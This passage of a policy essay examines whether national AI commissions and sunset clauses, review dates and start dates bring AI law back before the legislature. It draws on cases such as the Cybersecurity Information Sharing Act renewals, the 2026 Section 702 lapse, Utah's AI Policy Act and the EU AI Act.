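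The forums did not stop others from legislating, though. The Senate Rules Committee voted on three bills about AI in elections the day the roadmap came out. None became law, but the forums were probably not the reason.

A national AI commission would have delayed little, because no frontier AI bill has been close to a decision in Congress. In June 2023, Ted Lieu, a California Democrat, and Ken Buck, a Colorado Republican, were among the sponsors of a bill to create one. It would have had twenty members, split evenly between the parties, and a final report due within about a year. The bill died. If it had passed that autumn, members of Congress looking for bill text in September 2026 could have started from recommendations nearly two years old. Some would have been out of date, but the arguments about preemption and testing have changed less than the models have.

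A commission can still do harm by making it look as if Congress has responded, which lets the pressure for a law fade. The risk is greatest when an alarm is fresh, which is also when commissions do their best work. The political scientist Jordan Tama found in *Terrorism and National Security Reform* (2011) that commissions formed in response to a crisis were more likely than others to bring about reform. The 9/11 Commission is the standard example. Congress created it in November 2002, it reported in July 2004, and its main proposals on intelligence became law that December.

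The current proposal closest to that model is *A Congressional Commission on AI Risk is Overdue* (Baird, 2026). Zoë Baird, who advised the commerce secretary in the Biden administration, wants a bipartisan commission to make its first report in six months. It would cover the government's role, developers' duties, the sharing of information about risks, and agreements with other countries, including China. The commission would include the leaders of the relevant congressional committees, which seems to have helped the Solarium Commission. It would also include AI developers, who know the most but would be negotiating their own rules.

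Baird lists independent reviewers inside AI companies and government safety review as steps to take at once. That partly answers the charge that a commission postpones action, but it assumes that Congress could agree on those steps without the commission. One of Baird's precedents, a post-Cold War commission on the intelligence agencies, is also less encouraging than it sounds. It recommended in 1996 that the agencies turn toward new threats such as terrorism, but nothing obliged Congress to return to the recommendation, and the 9/11 Commission later found that the agencies had still not adapted by 2001.

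## Do sunset clauses and review dates bring AI law back to the legislature?

Congress could ignore the 1996 commission's advice on terrorism because doing so left the law unchanged. Legislators can make a subject harder for their successors to ignore with a sunset clause, which ends a law, or part of one, on a set date unless the legislature renews it. This moves the subject from discretionary to compulsory business.

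Congress has put expiry dates in laws since its first substantive one, the Impost Act of 1789, which taxed imports and was set to expire in 1796. Adler and Wilkerson find that short-term laws have become more frequent since the 1960s, and they think the main reason is scarce attention. A busy Congress tends to leave a program alone until something goes wrong. An expiry date brings members and officials back to it on a schedule, while the problems are still small.

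Political scientist Thad Hall came to a similar view in *Authorizing Policy* (2004), a book about laws that approve a program for only a few years. Hall treats these short-term authorizations as a tool for committees. The need for renewal gives a committee a regular reason to hold hearings, some leverage over the agency that runs the program, and a claim on floor time.

### Present and future majorities

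Temporary and permanent laws pass through the same procedures. The only formal difference is that a temporary law expires unless the legislature renews it. Gersen (2007) argues in *Temporary Legislation* that this small difference has large effects because legislating takes so much effort. Supporters must work to pass a law and then to defend it against repeal or amendment. A temporary law is probably easier to pass. It also needs less defending, since opponents have little reason to attack a law in its second year if it will end in its third, but its supporters have to pass it again if they want to keep it.

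Suppose a permanent AI law takes its sponsors 10 units of effort to pass and 1 unit in each later year to defend. A three-year version takes 7 units to pass, none to defend, and 7 at each renewal. Over six years, the permanent law takes 15 units and the temporary one takes 14. Over nine years, they take 18 and 21. Gersen concludes that neither form clearly takes less effort overall. Short terms probably increase the total effort of passing the law, but they reduce the effort of defending it between renewals.

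A sunset clause moves part of the work to a later legislature, which may be occupied with a war or a budget fight when the date arrives. The present majority gains some control over the future agenda but puts its own bargain at risk, because a later majority can let the law expire by doing nothing. In 1789, Elbridge Gerry argued for an end date on import taxes because, without one, the president or a single chamber could block their repeal.

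What can pass when a temporary law comes up for renewal depends heavily on the policy that would apply if the law expired. *The Pivotal Politics of Temporary Legislation*, a 2015 article by Jason Oh, models renewal and finds that it depends on the underlying permanent policy and whether certain key legislators can accept that policy. As an invented example, suppose the strictness of federal AI rules runs from 0 (no rules) to 10, and no bill can pass without the vote of a senator who prefers 3 and votes for whichever option is closer to 3.

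- A temporary law at 6 expires, so the alternative is 0. The senator will accept anything up to 6, and the law survives.
- An election then replaces this senator with one who prefers 1. The new senator will accept nothing above 2, so the law shrinks or lapses.
- A permanent law at 6 would have stayed at 6 after the same election, as long as members who wanted strict rules could block its repeal.

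In this example, evidence about how well the law worked matters only if it changes what the decisive senator wants.

### Four kinds of date

Legislators use the word "sunset" loosely for several arrangements, and they put very different amounts of pressure on a legislature.

| Kind of date | What happens if the legislature does nothing | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Full expiry | The legal power or duty ends | US surveillance authority under Section 702 |
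| Expiry of funding authority | The program usually continues, if Congress still gives it money | Hundreds of federal programs |
| Mandatory review | The law stays as it is | The Federal Communications Commission's review of telecommunications rules in every even-numbered year |
| Delayed start date | The law takes effect | Colorado's AI law of 2024 |

The expiry of a provision can increase regulation. The Congressional Research Service's *Expiring Health Provisions* lists temporary delays and moratoria among the provisions that expire. When a moratorium ends, whatever it held back takes effect. The best-known federal AI proposal with an end date is a ban on state laws, so its expiry would allow more regulation.

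### Lapsed programs that still get money

The US Congress has the most experience with the second row of the table. Normally, an authorization sets up a program and may suggest how much to spend on it, often for a fixed number of years. An appropriation then provides the money. The Congressional Budget Office's *Expired and Expiring Authorizations of Appropriations* (2026) counts 1,447 funding authorizations that had expired before fiscal year 2026 began. The office could match 512 of them to money that Congress provided anyway, a total of $494 billion.

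There were 1,118 lapsed authorizations in 2022, and ExecutiveGov, a news site on federal business, reported that about 44 percent of them had expired more than ten years earlier. By 2024 the number had grown to 1,264, according to the Congressional Budget Office's *Expired and Expiring Authorizations of Appropriations for Fiscal Year 2024*. The money involved has not grown as steadily, and totaled $516 billion in 2024.

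Lapsed authorizations have little effect because Congress sets aside its own rules. Both chambers restrict spending on programs without a current authorization. The Congressional Institute, a nonprofit that works on how Congress operates, explained in 2017 that the House waives its rule when it brings up a spending bill, and that the Senate's rule is weaker. Members would rather do that than shut down part of the government. By then, the Department of Homeland Security had gone without a reauthorization since its creation in 2003, and the Federal Election Commission since 1981. Bob Walker, a former congressman who used to challenge such spending on the floor, said that agencies "don't care" now but would demand authorizations if Congress enforced the rules.

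Defense is the exception. Congress has passed a defense authorization act every year for more than half a century. The Pentagon could probably also keep most of its money without one, so the deadline alone doesn't explain why the act passes every year. The armed services committees routinely finish the bill, and hundreds of members want something in it.

Once a committee loses the habit of renewing programs, it is hard to recover. In *Reinvigorating congressional reauthorizations*, a memo to a House committee on modernizing Congress, Adler cites a longtime staffer's judgment that some committees' ability to renew programs has atrophied so badly that members and staff hardly know the process. Adler suggests better-paid nonpartisan staff and a limit on how long a program can run on stopgap funding before it must close. Representative Cathy McMorris Rodgers proposed a gentler penalty in 2016,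 under which a program without authorization would get 90 percent of its old funding in the first year and 85 percent in the next.

An expiry date on the budget of a federal AI testing institute would most likely be of this weak kind. It might prompt a hearing, but if it didn't, the institute would carry on under aging instructions.

### Four deadlines for one cybersecurity law

Full expiry puts more pressure on Congress, but that pressure may not lead to a review. Congress set the Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015 to expire after ten years. The act protects companies from lawsuits, including antitrust suits, when they share information about cyber threats with the government or each other.

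1. The law expired on September 30, 2025, as the government shut down.
2. The bill that reopened the government on November 12 revived the law until January 30, 2026, according to Inside Privacy's *Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015 Reauthorized Through January 2026*.
3. It lapsed again for a few days. A spending act signed on February 3 extended it to September 30 and covered the earlier gap retroactively, as Wiley Connect's *Congress Reauthorizes CISA 2015 Through September* explains.
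4. DiMolfetta (2026), in *Stopgap funding bill temporarily extends key cyber info-sharing law*, reported the next extension, to December 11.

On December 8 the House released another stopgap bill, which would fund the government to March 19, 2027, and extend the law again (Matishak, 2026, *Major cyber info-sharing law would get a brief reprieve*). The Trump administration had repeatedly asked for a multiyear renewal. Banks and utilities had too, and they wanted Congress to use the defense bill to extend the law to 2035 (DiMolfetta, 2026, *Industry groups urge Congress to renew cyber threat-sharing law through defense authorization*).

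The law needs the kind of review that sunsets are supposed to bring. Congressional Research Service's *The Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015* (2026) points out that the law's definitions don't specifically address AI, and don't explicitly cover home routers or the systems that run pipelines and dams. Yet Hunton's *Congress Extends Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015 Through September 2026* notes that the February extension made no substantive changes. The other extensions were also riders on funding bills, whose drafters had good reason to avoid a fight over definitions.

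The main obstacle was Rand Paul, who chaired the Senate Homeland Security Committee and refused a long renewal unless it also barred the government from pressing social media companies to restrict speech. Roll Call's *Cyber information-sharing law stuck in Senate stalemate* (2026) describes bipartisan support for a long extension, a unanimous House committee vote for one, and a crowded calendar after the midterms. If 60 senators supported a long extension, leaders could have overridden Paul by spending a week or two of floor time. This case comes closer than any of the AI episodes to a widely supported bill failing for lack of time, but the Senate never held a vote that would have shown whether 60 senators supported it.

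The damage so far looks modest. Michael Daniel, who leads an alliance of companies that share threat information, told Roll Call that existing members had not changed much, but he thought the uncertainty might have discouraged new organizations from joining. He also said the fight had distracted people from other cybersecurity questions, which is a problem for a clause meant to direct attention. He wanted a medium-length extension of the current text to give Congress time to update the law for threats such as distillation attacks, in which someone copies a model's abilities by training another model on its answers.

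### Surveillance under Section 702

Section 702 of the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act, which lets US agencies collect foreigners' communications from American companies, is the best example of what sunsets can achieve and also a warning about them. Congress created it in 2008 with an end date and set a new one at each renewal. The Congressional Research Service's *FISA Section 702 and the 2024 Reforming Intelligence and Securing America Act* reports that Congress has generally used these renewals to change the law. The 2024 renewal, for instance, wrote into statute the approvals FBI staff need before they search the collected data for Americans. Such searches fell from 119,383 in 2022 to 7,413 in 2025, according to *The restoration of FISA Section 702 and the warrant dispute* (2026). The FBI already had those procedures internally, so the statute doesn't explain the whole drop. But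 an agency that has to ask for its powers again every few years has a good reason to tighten its own rules first.

The 2024 act ran for two years, to April 20, 2026. On April 17, Congress extended it by ten days because libertarian-leaning House Republicans were demanding votes on new privacy limits (Hawaii Tribune-Herald, *Congress punts on surveillance powers after failing to authorize a long-term extension*, 2026). On April 30, the House voted 261 to 111 for six more weeks (Bloomberg Government, *Congress Approves Six-Week Patch of Controversial Spy Powers*, 2026). On June 11, it rejected a third extension, 198 to 218. By then the dispute was only partly about surveillance. Most Democrats would not vote for the extension unless Trump withdrew Bill Pulte as his choice for acting director of national intelligence, while some conservatives still wanted reforms (Axios, *House rejects last-ditch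 FISA extension ahead of Friday deadline*, 2026). The authority expired on June 12.

Congress had time for Section 702. The House voted on it repeatedly in eight weeks, but members could not agree. A deadline brings a subject to the floor, but it also gives every group with a grievance a chance to hold up renewal, and an AI law with an expiry date would offer the same opportunity.

The Congressional Research Service's *The Impact of FISA Section 702's Repeal* (2026) confirms that the statute was automatically repealed, but the surveillance continued. A court approves the program's certifications once a year, and it had approved the latest set on March 17. The Brennan Center, a legal institute in New York, explains that a clause in the law keeps these certifications valid until they run out, even if the statute expires first. Yahoo tested an earlier version of the clause by refusing to comply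 during a brief lapse in 2008, and the court ordered it to obey. The real deadline was therefore March 2027. An immediate halt would have been serious, since the government says that more than 60 percent of the president's daily intelligence briefing draws on Section 702, according to Michigan Public (2026). A clause like this prevents such a halt, which makes a lapse safe but also more likely.

The renewal then became a clear example of Gersen's conflict between present and future majorities. In November, members of both parties wanted to restore the program during the lame-duck session, possibly through the defense bill. Baratta (2026), in *Intelligence Hawks Plot to Sneak Through Warrantless Spying*, objected that the Democratic majority arriving in January would probably reform the program. More than 25 civil society groups wrote to Congress to oppose adding it so late without a proper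 debate and vote. Whoever controls the timing of a renewal can choose which Congress decides it. By December 8, senators were still discussing a year-end package that might include the renewal.

### Sunsets spend future attention

Suppose a legislature passes ten new AI laws a year, each with a three-year term, and always renews them for another three years. The laws from year 1 come up for renewal in years 4, 7 and 10, those from year 2 in years 5, 8 and 11, and so on.

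| Years | New laws a year | Renewals a year | Total a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 to 3 | 10 | 0 | 10 |
| 4 to 6 | 10 | 10 | 20 |
| 7 to 9 | 10 | 20 | 30 |
| 10 to 12 | 10 | 30 | 40 |

Over twelve years, the legislature passes 120 new laws and 180 renewals. If it can handle 30 AI measures a year, it reaches that limit by year 7, and from year 10 renewals alone use all of its capacity.

Longer terms greatly reduce the number of renewals. With ten-year terms, there would be none until year 11, and then only 10 a year for the rest of that decade. Legislators would also have fewer decisions to make if they renewed only half of the expiring laws and either repealed the others or made them permanent. The number of decisions would then rise from 10 a year to 15, then 17.5, and never pass 20.

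At present rates, AI laws alone wouldn't overwhelm a legislature. The average state passed about three in 2025. If it kept up that pace and renewed each law every three years, it would face about nine renewals a year by years 10 to 12. But these would add to a backlog that is already too long. The Congressional Budget Office lists 308 funding authorizations set to expire during fiscal 2026, while the Senate passed 143 bills of all kinds in 2025. One bill can renew dozens of authorizations, so the two numbers aren't directly comparable, but Congress plainly can't review each program separately.

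Congress copes with expiring laws by letting authorizations lapse or by extending laws in bulk, as it did with the cybersecurity law. Bulk extensions get almost no floor time or scrutiny. Legislators who add sunsets to AI laws without adding staff to do the reviews can expect many bulk extensions.

Colorado passed the first general sunset law in 1976, and about half the states followed with laws that scheduled agencies to end unless legislators renewed them after a review. Gersen reports that the idea soon fell out of favor. The reviews were expensive for agencies and committees, and one critic concluded that they had abolished only trivial regulations. A 1979 federal version, sponsored by Senator Edward Kennedy, tried to deal with the attention problem directly but never passed. If a committee ignored the president's proposals for a group of agencies for a year, the proposals would have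 gone automatically to a vote in each chamber.

### The dates already in AI laws

Utah offers a small but encouraging example. Its AI Policy Act of 2024 required businesses to disclose some uses of generative AI and was to expire after a year. In the 2025 session, legislators extended it to July 2027 and narrowed the disclosure requirement, so the expiry date led them to revise the law as well as renew it. However, the act was short, and one party controlled the state government.

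California's SB 53 uses mandatory review instead. By January 1, 2027, and every year after that, a state department must recommend whether to update definitions such as "frontier model." If legislators ignore the advice, the old definitions stay in force.

The EU's AI Act relies on reviews too. Under the text EU lawmakers adopted in 2024, the European Commission checks every year whether to change the lists of high-risk uses and banned practices. It must also report on several parts of the act, including the fields that count as high-risk, by August 2028, and on the act as a whole by August 2029, then repeat each report every four years. The Commission can propose amendments with these reports if it thinks they are appropriate, but neither the Parliament nor the Council has to vote on anything, and the law continues unchanged if none of them acts.

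So far, the EU's start dates have done more than its review dates to bring AI law back to the legislature. The approaching start of the high-risk rules led to the Digital Omnibus more than two and a half years before the first of the larger reports was due. The Omnibus also added a banned practice, which is what the yearly check is for. But a start date mostly leads to requests for relief, and no similar date prompts anyone to notice that a rule has become too weak.

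*Lawmakers propose AI framework that would preempt state laws for 3 years* (Kelley, 2026) describes a bill that Obernolte and Trahan proposed in June. Its three-year ban on state AI laws would create a real deadline, because states could regulate AI development again when the ban ended. Companies that dislike fifty sets of rules would have to bring the subject back to Congress, and they have the lobbyists to do it. By then, Congress might also know how well the federal duties had worked.

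The short term is a concession to people who oppose preemption, and Gersen's method of valuing temporary laws gives a rough idea of its size. If the ban is worth the same amount to companies every year, and they discount each later year by 10 percent, a permanent ban is worth ten times the annual amount. A three-year ban with no chance of renewal is worth 2.71 times the annual amount, but 6.5 times if companies expect an 80 percent chance of renewal each time. Opponents who believe that Congress will keep extending the ban in funding bills are therefore conceding much more than three years. Congress has extended some "temporary" tax breaks this way since the late 1970s.

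### What should lapse

The case for sunset clauses is strongest where knowledge changes quickly. If the computing needed for a given level of AI performance halves every year, a threshold written into a statute is off by a factor of eight at the end of a three-year term. An agency can update the threshold sooner, but it usually can't decide whom the law should cover or whether federal law should override state law. Gersen also thinks temporary laws suit newly recognized risks, because a panic has time to subside before the second vote. After the attacks of September 11, 2001, Congress put end dates on some of the new powers in the USA PATRIOT Act. It debated those powers intensely in 2005, extended them for three months, and renewed most of them in March 2006.

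Kysar (2011), a legal scholar who opposes wide use of sunsets, disputes their main claimed benefit, arguing that they don't tend to give lawmakers better information or more flexibility. The cybersecurity law fits that criticism, and Utah's act fits Gersen's view. The difference seems to depend more on whether a few legislators had the time and votes to rewrite the text when the date came than on the clause itself.

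The risk that a temporary law will lapse depends on who gains if it does. The federal ban on certain assault weapons expired in 2004 after ten years, despite proposals to make it permanent, because its opponents only had to wait. A temporary duty on AI developers to report safety incidents would face a similar risk. The companies it binds would be free of it if Congress were distracted when it came up for renewal, or held up by a dispute like the one over Pulte. They might also invest less in complying with a law that could disappear. Combining a permanent safety duty with a temporary ban on state laws would avoid that problem, since the companies, which have more money than the other side, would need Congress to renew the ban.

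The exact expiration date also matters. The 2015 cybersecurity law was set to expire for the third time on September 30 of an election year. That is about the worst choice, because members are leaving to campaign and a funding bill is available to carry a short extension. The spring of a new Congress's first year would be better, because the floor is less busy and anyone who wants to rewrite the law has most of two years left to do it.
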